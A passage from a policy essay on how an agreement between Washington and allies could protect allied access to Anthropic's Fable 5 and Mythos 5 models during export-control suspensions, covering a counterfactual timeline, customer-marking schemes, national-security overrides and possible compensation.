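| Friday, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Officials can still press for this, but must say which model is dangerous and why |
| Friday, 5.21 p.m. | The Commerce Department requires a licence for every foreign user of both models | An emergency order suspends Fable 5 for seven days; the grid operator keeps Mythos 5 |
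| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Everyone loses both models | The public loses Fable 5; the operator moves that work to an older model with reserved capacity |
| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's engineers have arrived in Washington | Allied testers work on the same evidence |
| Friday 19 June, 5.21 p.m. | The ban continues, after talks stalled on Tuesday | The order lapses unless Washington has given the Dutch government a written finding |
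| 26 June | Listed American organisations regain Mythos 5 | The operator has had it throughout |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models | If the ban has lasted this long, the operator regains Fable 5 with American users |

The operator would have kept Mythos 5 because the stated danger was a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so the bypass gave them little new.

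Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. Other press reports named a company, which said the suspicion had no basis. Under the eligibility clause, officials who were really worried about a customer would have had to name it. The United States would have raised its suspicion with the South Korean government before the firm got an account, and nobody would have been surprised by a longer list.

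Fable 5's fate on 19 June is harder to predict. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code that Fable 5 wrote in Amazon's report, so the bypass would score low on how far it takes users beyond existing tools. But officials cited a National Security Agency review as proof of the danger, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that summarises press reports.

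Washington could have written a finding based on that review and kept the ban until its testers accepted a fix. The Dutch government would have had reasons and a list of conditions, but still no access to Fable 5. At best, the operator would have regained access 12 days earlier than users did.

The agreement would also have required Anthropic to distinguish the operator's account from others. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in June. Knowing their location would not have been enough, because the order covered foreigners living in the United States unless they were lawful residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Sorting by organisation is easier. Each enrolled account would carry a marker, and cloud companies and software firms that resell the model would have to pass the marker on with every request.

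Companies would need months to build this. Greenberg Traurig warned that some products switch automatically to the newest model, so a customer might be using a restricted model without choosing it. But the Commerce Department ended up sorting by organisation too, in its letter of 26 June. An engineer in Rotterdam with a personal subscription would have no marker and would lose Fable 5 along with the public.

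The marker has a serious drawback for allies, because if a developer can separate users cleanly, Washington can cut off one ally without Americans noticing. In June, Americans lost the models as well, which gave American companies and security experts a reason to complain on everyone's behalf.

Better sorting might not have kept the models running that Friday. Axios reports that Amodei telephoned Lutnick after receiving the letter, and that when he realised it meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export controls restrict foreigners, so officials who wanted a complete shutdown would have needed another power to cut off American users.

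### Promises that national security can override

A president who believed that a model endangered Americans would suspend access to it whatever the agreement said, and negotiators could not give up this power. Congress insists on a right to cancel government arms sales and would probably want something similar for AI. A later administration could also withdraw from an agreement that Congress had not approved.

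The Commerce Department clearly intends to keep its options open. In his letter lifting the June controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short of its commitments, according to DW. In July Kessler, the export-control official, told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order, S&P Global reports.

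International trade law shows how little an outside judge can do. Its rules let a state break its commitments when necessary to protect its essential security interests. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review a state's use of this exception. In 2022 other panels ruled that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not qualify for it, but the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

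American courts might offer a little more. The export control law exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, but a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers. According to Harvard Law Review, that argument has some force. Under the department's rules, a release must reveal the underlying technology, which an answer from Fable 5 does not do. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States also leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

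Allies and developers should therefore not let the agreement state that remote use is an export, since that would settle this open question in Washington's favour. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular approach, in which the department would publish the technical features that make a model dangerous. The rule would apply to every developer, and allies could read it before they came to depend on a model.

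A promise that the US government can break may still affect its decisions. Officials who have to write a finding may notice that a narrower order would work, and a deadline gives the ally's supporters in Congress a date on which to ask questions. Merchant argues that withdrawing technology from a partner whose value the United States has publicly affirmed is politically damaging. But the government had publicly affirmed the value of many of the allies it cut off in June, and the prospect of political damage evidently did not prevent that 18-day cutoff.

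The agreement could also require Washington to compensate allies for some overrides. Washington already pays termination costs when it cancels an arms sale in an emergency, and it could agree to pay an ally's costs of switching to another model if a suspension lasted more than seven days without a finding. Congress would have to provide the money, and officials would object that nobody should have to weigh a budget against an urgent danger. But Washington would owe nothing if it gave its reasons within the seven days.

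The most reliable clauses are those the supplier carries out before any dispute begins. An ally that already holds a copy of a modest model, its own logs and a full set of test results will still have them if Washington breaks the agreement. Promises of notice, restored access and fair procedure are less reliable because they would then depend on the goodwill of the government that broke the agreement.
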